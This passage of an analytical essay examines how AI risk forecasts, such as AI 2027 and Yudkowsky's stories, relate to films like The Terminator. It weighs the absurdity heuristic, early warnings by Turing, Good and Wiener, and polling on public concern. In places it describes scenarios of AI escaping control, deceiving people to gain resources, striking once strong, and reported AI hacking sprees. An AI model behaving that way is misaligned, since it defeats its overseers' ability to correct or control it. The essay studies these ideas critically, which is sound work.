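| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
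| A leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI was at $500 billion as of October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | about 0–2 months |

They estimated that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. The 65% is an average across categories of predictions. Across the individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. They preferred the lower figure because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which would otherwise dominate the average.

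They used the result to revise the forecast. At 65% of the expected speed, every remaining stage takes 1/0.65, or about 1.54, times as long. In the story, the rise to superintelligence happens during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. Multiplying by 1.54 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved the range to mid-2028 through mid-2030. Their own median dates for fully automated coding, 2029 for Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for Lifland, were also later than the story's.

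People who grade their own predictions have an incentive to be generous, but these forecasters included several admissions they could have left out. They say their passage about how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it, so it was an easy prediction. They also found an error in a graph they had shared of time horizons, which measure how long a task can be, in the working time of skilled people, before an AI's success rate falls below a chosen level. Using an 80% success rate, progress was 1.04 times as fast as on a central path from their model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the path in the faulty graph. A reader can therefore call the same prediction a success or a failure, depending on which version counts as the original.

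Uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up software research, scored poorly for a different reason. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it had overestimated the uplift in early 2025 because an important trial had not yet been published. In that trial, experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI. By the end of 2025, the estimated uplift had only reached about the level the project had once assumed for the start of the year. A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently one of the graders, makes the same point and adds that revenue had since moved further ahead of the prediction.

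Other predictions were too vague to grade well. Readers complained that "frequently updated" models could mean monthly releases or daily retraining, and that *AI 2027* didn't specify which company was in the lead. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* made a more serious complaint, that revenue and test scores get rigorous grades, but nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned, meaning that it really has the goals its makers intended, until something goes badly wrong. So far the grades are evidence about how fast AI is improving, but much weaker evidence about whether an AI will turn against people, which is the part of *AI 2027* that most resembles *The Terminator*.

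Kokotajlo had tried the method before, in a 2021 post called "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got nearly everything right, and then lists some misses. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game *Diplomacy* in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not appear. His mistakes therefore do not all come from expecting too much too soon. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, worked on *AI 2027*, so his praise counts for less than the list of errors.

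A written scenario also lets critics commit to predictions of their own. *My AI Predictions for 2027* called *AI 2027* far off and predicted that by the end of 2027 nothing "particularly scary" would happen and AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself. These predictions have a deadline, but the two sides could easily disagree over what counts as scary. Nobody could have challenged Cameron's film in the same way, because he never offered it as a forecast, gave no measurements for the years before the war, and had no estimate to revise when the war did not happen.

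### Do safety writers break their own rule?

A scenario writer breaks the rule against fictional evidence if the only reason for expecting an event is that it happens in the scenario. *AI 2027* mostly avoids this, but its disclaimers don't protect readers from availability bias. Someone who says "we will lose control in 2027, as in *AI 2027*" is making the same mistake as someone who cites Skynet.

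*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025, also contains a story, about an AI called Sable that escapes its makers' control and causes human extinction. The choice is striking because Yudkowsky once compared fiction to a vampire that people should not invite into the house. He and Soares present the story as one possible route to extinction and rest their conclusion on arguments elsewhere in the book. The distinction is reasonable in principle, since someone can be sure that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing where any molecule will go. But it means that the story, while it helps readers picture the argument, can't be used to test it. If nothing like Sable's escape happens, Yudkowsky and Soares can say that they never predicted the details.

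Yudkowsky's dialogue about Klurl and Trapaucius has drawn a more direct accusation. He says it is best read as nonfiction in a fictional frame. Klurl and Trapaucius are robots travelling to a planet that turns out to hold modern humanity. Trapaucius released a simple self-copying chemical there long ago, and on his last visit, 20,000 years earlier, he found creatures who made stone axes and bows. He is certain they cannot have built nuclear weapons since, partly because their bodies produce too little energy to spin a centrifuge fast enough to separate uranium. Klurl answers that clever creatures with weak hands would build stronger tools and find other sources of power. The two also argue about whether such creatures would naturally do as their maker wishes, as some people expect of a well-trained AI.

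One reader accused Yudkowsky of committing his own fallacy, because Klurl keeps suggesting specific possibilities that turn out to be true and looks wise only because the author has based the planet on Earth. The reader parodied this with a character who worries that a random circuit will print 8,888,888,888, gives no reason for expecting that number, and is proved right. Another reader defended the dialogue, arguing that Klurl's examples come from real human history, so they are not fictional evidence, and that he offers them only to show that Trapaucius should not rule such things out. On this defence, the coincidence makes the plot less believable, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Yudkowsky commented that he was writing for people who still believe that training an AI towards the right behaviour gives it a reason to have the right motives.

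The defence succeeds for the argument about centrifuges, which anyone can make without robots. People did build nuclear weapons with weak hands, so a proof that they couldn't must contain a mistake. The defence fails if readers take the dialogue to show how probable danger is. As another commenter noted, many planets seeded with early life might produce very few technological civilizations. The dialogue presents one planet, which the author chose because he knew how things turned out there. The same limit applies to the lesson about training. Humans did not end up with the goals that a simple account of evolution might suggest, which is a counterexample to the claim that training always produces the intended motives. But it doesn't show how often a different process, run by engineers who can inspect and correct the results, will fail.

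### Do predictions of doom follow the shape of a film?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made a different criticism in 2024, arguing in Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* that safety writers' scenarios simplify events the way films do. He thinks it silly to dismiss a scenario as science fiction, since self-driving cars and talking computers were science fiction a generation ago. His example of simplification is *The Imitation Game*, in which the mathematician Alan Turing has a sudden idea in a bar, runs back to his machine and breaks the German codes within minutes. About six people seem to do all the work. In reality, codebreakers already knew the idea, refinements took months, and thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre.

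Lee says it is "not a good sign" that predictions of doom feel like scripts. By itself, that feeling is weak evidence against the predictions, because real events sometimes have dramatic turning points too. But he also gives a reason for doubting each storytelling convention, and those reasons need to be answered separately.

The first convention is the moment that changes everything, like Neo's choice of the red pill in *The Matrix*. Lee finds it in Bostrom's 2014 account of an AI that designs a better version of itself, which then designs a better one, perhaps reaching superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Lee replies that this process has already begun and is gradual. Meta reported more than 30 uses of its earlier or related Llama models to filter or generate training data for Llama 3.1, yet the number of people credited grew from about 170 for Llama 2 to 736 for Llama 3.1.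 Lee argues that AI will already be doing most of the work by the time it takes over the rest, so productivity need not jump.

His evidence counts against a transformation within minutes, but the last step of the argument does not follow. Suppose AI does a share *p* of the work in almost no time while people do the rest at their old speed. The project then runs 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. With 95% of the work automated, it runs 20 times as fast, and with 99%, 100 times. The final few per cent matter far more than the first 50, which only double the speed. One of Lee's readers made the same point, that self-improvement becomes dominant only once AI removes the last human bottlenecks. Other bottlenecks could remain, including the time needed to run experiments and build data centres. The AI Futures Project says that doubling coding speed would make AI research much less than twice as fast because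 computing power is scarce.

The second convention is the unique individual, such as Spider-Man. Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to become a "singleton" that controls the world. Lee expects companies to run many copies of each model for different customers, because a single copy could not use all the available computing power efficiently. A person attacked by one AI could then ask another for help, much as a chess player with good software can hold her own against a computer. The graders of *AI 2027* found a narrow lead among American companies, which supports Lee. But copies of one model share the same training, so if that training gave them a hidden fault, they might all fail in the same way. The chess comparison also assumes that defence is about as easy as attack, which is true in chess but may not be true for a computer network or a disease.

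Lee next criticizes the idea of a machine with a human personality, such as HAL or C-3PO. He acknowledges that newer scenarios, by Holden Karnofsky and Dan Hendrycks, involve billions of AIs instead of one villain, but suspects that these writers still imagine AIs with human greed and ambition. The software in a Waymo self-driving taxi retains nothing after a ride ends. He thinks it makes sense for people to choose the destination themselves and leave the steering to an AI. An AI scientific assistant might suggest breaking into someone's data centre to finish an experiment sooner, but nobody would have reason to give it the power to do that.

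The paperclip example shows that an AI can be dangerous without being greedy. Lee's stronger argument is about how much independence companies will allow AI, but AI use has changed since he wrote. The AI Futures Project judged in early 2026 that people were using coding agents with increasing autonomy, and quoted a report that one of them, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025. An agent that can write and run programs has some of the means to break into a computer, whether or not anyone intended to grant them. Lee also responds to an argument he attributes to the writer Gwern Branwen, that competition will favour AI that acts over AI that waits for approval. He says companies can leave tactics to AI and keep strategy for people. That would work if the two stayed separate, but many small tactical choices can commit a company to a strategy that nobody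 approved.

The last convention is the misunderstood genius whose ideas are too advanced for anyone else. Lee answers that Turing was good at explaining himself and taught his methods to other mathematicians, so a superhuman AI should be able to explain its recommendations to the people who must approve them. It may well be able to, but approval protects people only if the explanation is honest or the approvers can tell when it isn't. Turing's superiors had a simple check. His machine searched for possible settings of the German cipher machine, and the codebreakers tried those settings on a message to see whether they got readable German. People who approve a ten-year plan from an AI might have to wait most of the ten years to see whether it works.

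Lee's list omits the survivors who fight back, the convention that matters most to Bostrom's argument about good stories. Correcting for screenwriters' habits would make a sudden leap by a lone machine seem less likely, as Lee says, but it would do the same for a heroic human victory.

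## How a resemblance to films makes a claim sound absurd

Lee gave reasons for doubting AI scenarios that resemble films. A listener can also dismiss such scenarios without a specific reason, just because they sound absurd to her. Yudkowsky examined this reaction, the absurdity heuristic, in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (September 2007).

This shortcut treats whatever looks unlike ordinary experience as improbable. He calls it the mirror image of the representativeness heuristic, by which people judge something likely because it resembles a typical case, as the students did when they bet on the greener sequence of die rolls. His examples of things that sound improbable are an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, machines thinking and dead people coming back to life. Physics all but rules out the unscrambling egg, whereas thinking machines were merely unfamiliar, but both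 can produce the same feeling of absurdity.

He suspects that people react more strongly when an absurd claim affects a plan or suggests a swindle. A man who says he saw a little blue man in the street just seems odd. He will meet a much sharper response if he asks for someone's wallet and promises that the little blue man will bring a pot of gold in return. Yudkowsky had noticed similarly sharp objections to forecasts of future technology. Warnings about AI often also come with requests for money or regulation.

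### When the shortcut becomes a bias

The shortcut usually works. Most objects fall when people let go of them, so a listener is right to doubt a story about one that rose. Absurdity bias is the error of using the shortcut where it does not work, or where better information should override it. Yudkowsky describes three situations where this happens.

Sometimes people know the underlying laws and can calculate the answer. A ten-litre helium balloon displaces about 12 grams of air, while the helium weighs less than 2 grams and the rubber perhaps 3. The balloon is about 7 grams lighter than the air it displaces, so it rises. Anyone who has done this calculation should ignore the feeling that objects don't fall upwards, though Yudkowsky thinks many people would find that hard until they saw the balloon rise.

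His historical example is the American radio inventor Lee de Forest. In 1913, accusers charged him with fraud for selling shares in the Radio Telephone Company. De Forest had said that radio would carry the human voice across the Atlantic within a few years, and they called his statements "absurd and deliberately misleading". Two years later, engineers sent speech from Virginia to Paris. The accusers were wrong about radio, but this example is less clear than the balloon, because investors could not settle the matter with a simple calculation, and a promoter can sell worthless shares in a technology that eventually works.

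In other cases people have no exact calculation but do have abstract information that should outweigh appearances. Yudkowsky mentions studies that found extra spending on medicine has no net effect on health. Someone might reject them because everyone knows that medicine cures people. The studies may be mistaken, but that common belief doesn't show that they are.

The shortcut can also fail when the world changes too much. Yudkowsky says that the future is usually absurd by present standards, because everyday rules do not stay the same for fifty years. He does not conclude that anything can happen, since as far as he knows, none of the twentieth century's surprises broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. A commenter replied that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version, and that physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy.

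AI risk belongs mainly with the cases in which the world changes too much for ordinary experience to be a guide. A listener who finds the danger absurd is relying on that experience, and nobody has lived with a superintelligence. She isn't ignoring a proof, though, because nobody can calculate what a superintelligence would do the way they can calculate a balloon's lift.

### Is "absurd" worse than "I don't know"?

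Yudkowsky goes further and says the absurdity heuristic has done "worse than maximum entropy" over the last few centuries. Maximum entropy here means giving every possible answer the same probability, which is 50% each for a yes-or-no question. On his account, people who called ideas "absurd" would have predicted better by saying "I don't know".

One commenter doubted this, because the absurd-sounding things that did happen are "a highly self-selected sample". People remember radio but forget most of the strange predictions that failed. The commenter thought that anyone who checked all the predictions made in 1900 would probably find the heuristic a fair bit better than maximum entropy. Another commenter quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown.

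Someone else defended Yudkowsky by observing that calling a claim "absurd" is a very confident prediction that it is false. If "absurd" means a probability of 1%, and one in ten of the claims a person calls absurd comes true, her one mistake lowers her accuracy by more than her nine correct dismissals raise it.

Logarithmic scoring makes it possible to check this. A forecaster who gave probability *p* to what actually happened receives a penalty:

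penalty = log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits

Someone who always says 50% receives a penalty of 1 bit per claim, whether or not the claim is true. Someone who says 1% receives a penalty of only 0.0145 bits if the claim is false, but 6.64 bits if it is true. Over a hundred claims, the penalties add up as follows.

| Claims that come true, out of 100 | Always saying 1% | Always saying 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 bits | 100 bits |
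| 10 | 68 bits | 100 bits |
| 15 | 101 bits | 100 bits |
| 30 | 200 bits | 100 bits |

If *f* is the share of claims that come true, a forecaster who says 1% and one who says 50% do equally well when 6.64*f* + 0.0145(1 − *f*) = 1, which gives *f* ≈ 0.149. The forecaster who says 1% therefore does worse only if more than about 15% of the claims come true. In the commenter's example 10% do, so she still does better than someone who says "I don't know", but worse than a forecaster who says 10%, whose total penalty would be about 47 bits. The example shows that she was overconfident, but not that Yudkowsky was right about maximum entropy.

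More extreme dismissals are riskier. Someone who gives each claim one chance in a thousand does worse than someone who gives each claim 50% once about 10% of the claims come true. For someone who gives each claim one chance in a million, the threshold is about 5%.

Nobody in the discussion had counted how many absurd-sounding claims come true, so Yudkowsky's statement about history is unproven. It is probably false for absurd-sounding claims as a whole, which include those about perpetual-motion machines and miracle cures. It might be true for a narrower group, such as careful technological forecasts made fifty years ahead.

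The commenter who raised the selection problem later distinguished two meanings of "absurd". It can mean that a claim looks implausible on the surface, which is some evidence against it, or that the claim's probability is below 1%. The commenter agreed with Yudkowsky that surface implausibility alone can't justify such a low figure for a prediction about the distant future. This conclusion is weaker than Yudkowsky's but better supported. A listener may reasonably lower her estimate of AI risk somewhat because it sounds strange, but strangeness alone doesn't justify an estimate of one in a million.

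### Silliness and the "Terminator centre"

People sometimes laugh at an idea for reasons unrelated to how likely it is. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the University of Oxford, described these reasons in the Uehiro Centre's 2012 *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*. His silliness heuristic is the habit of ignoring a message without thinking about it because it seems silly on the surface.

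Sandberg distinguishes epistemic, practical, social and political silliness. Suppose an official receives a proposal to fund research on the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe. She may find the claim epistemically silly because it seems obviously false, or because she knows of no credible experts who support it. It is practically silly if believing it would make no difference to anything she does. It is socially silly if her colleagues associate the subject with cranks, so that she would look foolish for reading about it. It is politically silly if it has few supporters, or if discussing it would harm her community or violate values that people hold sacred.

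A reader asked Sandberg whether this was the same as the absurdity heuristic. He answered that the absurdity heuristic covers only highly atypical things, mainly the epistemic cases, while silliness also covers practical, social and political reasons for rejecting an idea. He allowed that silliness might be several related heuristics with the same effect on behaviour. The distinction matters because an argument can make a claim seem more probable without making it less embarrassing, so the official might privately put the risk at 10% and still not read the proposal.

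Sandberg also says that silliness spreads by association, as disgust does. People treat anything connected with a silly thing as silly, regardless of its merits. A picture from *The Terminator* beside an article may therefore be enough to make its warning about AI seem silly, even if the warning doesn't resemble the film's plot.

He had in mind the press coverage of the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk, which planned to study threats to human survival, including those from future technology. One headline was about a "Terminator centre" that would open at the university, and another was about "Cambridge boffins" who feared the "RISE of the MACHINES". The illustrations were always robot heads with red eyes.

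Sandberg explains the coverage as a loop. Editors look for striking contrasts, such as a staid old university studying wild future threats. They illustrate the story with images everyone knows, so they choose the Terminator even when the researchers have clearly explained that the real threat is very different. Other outlets copy the story and distort it further. Readers, including journalists who will write the next story, form their impression of the subject from the result.

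The headlines are good evidence that editors turned to the film, but weaker evidence that the coverage made readers think less of the research. Sandberg did not measure that effect. Some readers may have learned from the same headlines that Cambridge academics took the danger seriously.

### "It happens in a film, so it won't happen"

When a predicted disaster feels silly because it resembles a film, people sometimes conclude from the resemblance that it won't happen. In this simple form the argument is poor, since films also show shipwrecks and bank robberies, which do happen.

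*Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* gives a better version. The post tries to make gut scepticism about existential risk ("x-risk") from AI precise. In it, an imaginary sceptic called Bob may hear about a bad idea if it makes good science fiction, but is unlikely to otherwise. Of the ideas he has heard, those from science fiction will therefore be worse on average.

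Suppose there are 1,000 ideas about the future, of which 100 are sound, and science-fiction writers use 20 of the sound ideas and 180 of the unsound ones, a fifth of each. Bob hears all 200 of these, and experts tell him about all 100 sound ideas, including the 80 that no writer used. He has now heard 280 ideas, of which 100, or 36%, are sound. If he learns that a particular idea appears in science fiction, its chance of being sound falls to 20 in 200, or 10%.

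So a connection with science fiction can count against an idea, but only to a limited extent. Bob had thought the idea more likely to be sound because it had reached him. When he learns that he could have got it from a film, his confidence falls back to 10%, the share of sound ideas among the original thousand. If he then learns that experts also told him about it, his confidence should rise again, and the film no longer matters. Expert support makes the idea certain in this example, but it would not in reality, because real experts also pass on mistakes.

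A commenter on the post objected that the size of the adjustment depends on science fiction's record. If writers choose ideas because they look cool, and that has nothing to do with whether the ideas come true, Bob should not adjust for the writers' choice. The commenter added that the record is hard to interpret because fiction influences what engineers try to build. Tablet computers turned out to be practical, while jetpacks did not.

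### Did Hollywood invent the worry?

The worry about AI did not come only from films, which weakens the inference from them. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a lecture that BBC Radio broadcast on 15 May, Turing (1951) warned that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. He said the species would feel greatly humbled even if people kept such machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments. He called this a "new danger". In the same year he gave a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on a BBC discussion programme from Manchester. A timeline by Muehlhauser (2012) quotes his remark that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

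The British mathematician I. J. Good gave a lecture at an IBM laboratory in December 1958, mostly about neurons and the perceptron, an early design for a machine that learns to tell shapes apart. In the printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he reasons that people could set a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, as machines took over all the problems of science and technology. Whether this led to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

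Good's lecture contains both parts of the modern worry, that a machine could become very powerful and that it could have the wrong goals, and it has no villain. His forecast was poor. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which would have put it between about 1972 and 1989. His error is a reason to distrust confident dates, but it doesn't show that the mechanism is impossible.

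The American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) complained in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that many people had "pooh-poohed the dangers" because they assumed a machine could produce only what people had put into it. He countered that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, checkers programs could beat the people who had programmed them.

Wiener was particularly worried that a fast machine might finish a task long before its operators understood what it was doing, so they might not know when to turn it off until it was too late. He imagined a factory told to produce as many bottles as possible, whose owner goes bankrupt because the bottles don't sell. He also considered a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the games differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win by those rules even if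 the country did not survive. He concluded that people had to be sure the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really wanted.

Wiener published this 24 years before *The Terminator* and eight years before *2001*, so neither film can have caused the dismissals he complained about. Later films may have made such dismissals more common.

But fiction came first in a broader sense. Wiener himself cites Samuel Butler, a Victorian writer who predicted that machines might take control of mankind, and retells the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who can't stop an enchanted broom from fetching water. Burck (1964), in the *Fortune* feature *Will the computer outwit man?*, connected computers with the same fable, with Frankenstein's monster and with the androids of science-fiction magazines. Good returned to the subject in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good,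 1966), where he found it curious that people outside science fiction so seldom discussed whether such a machine would let its makers keep it under control. He thought science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously.

Scientists may therefore have got the fear from storytellers, but they added reasons that anyone can examine without the stories. Wiener's point about speed, for example, also applies to a driver who learns of an obstacle too late to brake, so it does not depend on the enchanted broom.

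In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), the AI researcher Yorick Wilks blames science fiction for the worry's more recent revival and argues that the genre helped motivate Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong. Wilks thinks HAL influenced this scenario, because HAL was also one of a kind, good at everything and committed to a fixed goal that the crew did not know about.

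Even if Bostrom got the idea from a film, as Wilks claims, it could still be true. Wilks's other objections are better, and they have nothing to do with HAL. He asks why a superintelligence would keep the same goals forever if it could override its own programming, and why several superintelligences wouldn't cooperate instead of fighting until one was left. One reply to the first question is that a system would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already had, so it would usually have a reason to refuse. Whether or not that reply succeeds, it concerns how AI would behave.

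### Dismissal as a first filter

Nobody has time to examine every alarming claim, so some quick dismissals are reasonable. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who does worry about AI catastrophe, made this case on behalf of his colleagues. As Krueger, in *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, points out, even considering an argument takes effort, and people need rules of thumb to decide which ones deserve it. He lists eight that the warnings about AI seem to fail:

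- The people who give the warnings are outsiders, not experts.
- Earlier alarms about new technology have a poor record.
- Nobody can explain concretely how the disaster would happen.
- The idea comes from science fiction.
- No test could show that it is false.
- The prediction is too extreme.
- It doesn't match researchers' experience of their own AI systems, which are "dumb as doorknobs".
- The danger is too far off for anyone to anticipate specific problems.

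Krueger wrote the list from the viewpoint of someone who knew little about the arguments, and some readers disliked it. One, a self-described senior safety researcher, complained that several items were intentional strawmen. Another thought the wording came close to mockery and would leave both sides feeling justified.

The eight rules are not equally good. The remark about doorknobs no longer describes the systems researchers train. The claim about outsiders was wrong from the start, given what Turing and Good had said. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recounts a 2014 warning by Stephen Hawking and leading AI researchers, and a 2023 statement that called extinction from AI a global priority. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* begins with "a well-known Hollywood plotline" and argues that the fear distracts people from harms such as mass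 surveillance. It acknowledges, however, that some of the field's top experts signed the 2023 statement.

One of Krueger's readers distinguished two ideas in the rule about testing. The first is that researchers work better when they quickly find out whether they are right, and the difficulty of doing this in AI safety had kept the reader out of the field for years. The second is that people should believe only what somebody has already tested, which would be useless for claims about the future or for any claim that would be disastrous to test.

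The poor record of earlier alarms is a separate objection from the resemblance to films, and it is harder to answer. *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* supports it with the growth in the total value of what people consume, which has continued for about 12,000 years despite many disasters and which extinction would end. A commenter replied that no civilization can have a record of its own past extinctions, so the trend would look equally reassuring just before one. This reply weakens the trend as evidence of safety, but it gives no reason to think that AI in particular will end the growth.

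Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, defends dismissal more generally in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*. He had made fun of Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, and a reader asked whether he was showing absurdity bias. Alexander answered that every argument rests on an absurdity judgement somewhere. If he calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget, he would still be assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. If he checked their past projects, he would be assuming that they have no secret construction technology. At some point he has to stop checking and trust his sense of what is ridiculous.

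He thinks it is fine to end a conversation once everyone agrees, but not when informed people disagree and one side answers with ridicule. When he was young, he looked for rebuttals to a book of studies that claimed to prove extrasensory perception, and found only sceptics calling the idea absurd. The sceptics were probably right, but they didn't help him find the mistakes in the studies.

Alexander recommends that people thinking alone record their predictions. If a third of the things they consider 1% likely happen, they are dismissing ideas too early. That rate is far above 15%, so they really would do better to say "I don't know". He also suggests asking why a claim has come up. Someone who wonders for no reason whether a random number up to a million will be 282,058 can forget about it. But when a government spends $500 billion on a plan, anyone who calls it absurd should be able to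 explain why the government believes in it. This test would favour dismissing the worry about AI if films fully explained it, but Good and Wiener had other reasons to worry.

If everyone dismisses claims that resemble science fiction, and each person trusts that someone else has checked them, an idea can look thoroughly refuted when nobody has examined it. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), Krueger recalls assuming that AI researchers must have good reasons for not worrying about extinction. After ten years in the field, he concluded that the main reasons were cultural and historical. By his account, several waves of failed hype had led most researchers to stop asking what would happen if they succeeded, and they were too quick to call the worry science fiction when outsiders asked. In his experience, many did not know the arguments.

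Sandberg says in his Uehiro Centre post that the effort put into checking a claim should depend on how likely it seems, how much it would matter if true, and how much later work an early investigation would save. If experts gave very different estimates of the chance that an asteroid would hit the Earth, most people would pay astronomers to find out more, but few would pay for a study of the risk from summoning demons. Many people treat AI risk like the risk from demons, but Sandberg thinks the disagreement among experts should make them hesitate to do so.

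Readers of *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* sensibly suggested using rules of thumb to help decide whether to look at the details, then relying mostly on the arguments themselves. The rules of thumb should still carry some weight, because a convincing argument may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. The post's writer thought Yudkowsky's model of AI progress implied a risk of about 99%, but settled on roughly 60% after allowing for the chance that the model was wrong.

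Krueger takes a similar view. He is unsure whether researchers who have seen only a few headlines about Elon Musk have any duty to look further, but he thinks they should not refuse to consider a well-made case from someone they respect. A researcher who hears such a case and still disagrees should be able to say which step she rejects, rather than only comparing the case to *The Terminator*.

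## Two charges against the films: that they trivialize the risk and that they exaggerate it

The trivialization charge is that robot-uprising films make it easy for people to dismiss warnings about AI. Piper gave a compact version of it when answering Yglesias on *The Weeds* in March 2021. In skluug's transcript, she first says she doesn't think AI risk looks much like *The Terminator*. The story she then calls ridiculous includes both the hateful robots with guns and a lone time traveller.

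Piper was talking on a podcast and did not set out a formal argument. In full, the charge has five premises:

1. People first meet the idea of dangerous AI in films.
2. They regard those films as fantasy.
3. Real warnings resemble the films, so people treat the warnings as fantasy too.
4. As a result, people worry less about AI, or do less about it, than they otherwise would.
5. If the people who give the warnings disowned the films, they would repair the damage.

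Piper states or implies the first four, and she acts on the fifth when she begins by denying the resemblance. Any of the five could be false while the others are true. If only the fifth is false, the films do harm but denying the resemblance doesn't help.

### From the cinema to the dismissal

Nearly everyone knows the films. The humanities scholars Agar and Vilaça (2025) remark in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* that few people who hear a warning about Skynet ask what Skynet is. This shows that the film is familiar, but not that it is where people first came across the idea that AI might be dangerous. Researchers could ask people where they first came across that idea, and the first premise would fail if most of them named the news, school or their own use of chatbots.

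The answer probably depends on age and may be changing. *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes extinction by AI as a scenario "once chiefly identified with the Terminator movies". It traces the current version to several episodes in which AI systems seemed to escape their developers' control and went on hacking sprees. A teenager who followed those stories may have heard of rogue AI from the news before seeing any of Cameron's Terminator films.

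The second premise, that viewers regard the films as fantasy, is obviously true of the time travel but may not be true of Skynet. A viewer can be sure that nobody will send a cyborg back to 1984 and still think a defence network might act against its operators. Piper's description combines the hatred, the guns and the time traveller, so it doesn't show which of them people find ridiculous, and a survey would have to ask about each separately to find out.

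Polls suggest that many people take the idea of losing control of AI seriously. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that in various polls around 60% of people say they are concerned about it. The paper also cites polls in which the public considers a catastrophe unlikely. These findings are compatible because people can worry about something they think is unlikely, such as a house fire.

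The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris has proposed a version of the charge that applies even to people who believe the danger is possible. In his TED talk, as transcribed by Digitalcast, he says that if he had convinced his audience of a coming global famine, they would not think, "Interesting. I like this TED Talk." Famine isn't fun, he says, but "death by science fiction" is. Harris includes himself among the people who cannot muster an appropriate emotional response. If he is right, a person may accept a warning about AI and then do nothing because she enjoyed hearing it. His evidence is his own reaction and a guess about his audience's, but the idea could explain a gap between what people tell pollsters and what they do.

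The third premise is that the silliness of the films carries over to the warnings, as Sandberg's account of silliness by association would predict. Harris and Yudkowsky complained about this in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a conversation published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. Harris wanted to dismiss the "cartoon fear" that AIs will spontaneously turn malicious and send armies of robots to attack people, which he called a straw man they often ran into. Yudkowsky said people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article about the subject.

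This is good evidence that the two men often met the comparison, but it doesn't show that the comparison caused anyone's doubts. Earlier in the conversation, Yudkowsky imagines how an AI researcher might reject the claim that an AI would deceive people. The researcher knows how much work it takes to get a program to generate pictures of birds, and asks who would do all that work to make one good at deception. He has already reached his conclusion from his experience of programming when he adds, "This is a Hollywood plot." If real researchers reason like this, they would have the same doubts without the films.

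Yudkowsky answers the argument about effort by saying that he expects an AI to learn to deceive without anyone teaching it. He expects someone to build a system that learns about whatever it observes, including people, and this system would discover that people give more resources to an AI they believe is nice.

An experiment could separate the film's effect from other reasons for doubt. Researchers would give the same written warning to two randomly assigned groups and add a picture of the Terminator for one of them. If both groups found the warning equally credible, that would be evidence against the third premise, at least for pictures.

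The fourth premise, that concern or action falls, has some indirect support. Trippenbach and colleagues think films help audiences understand catastrophic risks but also blur serious debate with heroes and killer robots, which makes an AI takeover seem to belong with "superhero villains". When they tested messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilize people. They also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that the public ranks AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment.

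But Trippenbach and colleagues did not compare people who knew the films with people who didn't, and they offer three other explanations for the poor result. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and find it hard to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives. Any of these could make the theme unpopular even if *The Terminator* had never been made. The test also measured how well a message might mobilize people, not whether they believe it.

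Recent events count against an extreme form of the fourth premise, that forty-two years of *Terminator* films have made warnings about AI impossible to take seriously. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times, politicians had "fallen over each other" to propose legislation. The films may still have made people slower to take such warnings seriously. No one can observe what would have happened without the films, so the best substitute is to compare similar people who differ in what they have seen.

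### Denying the resemblance

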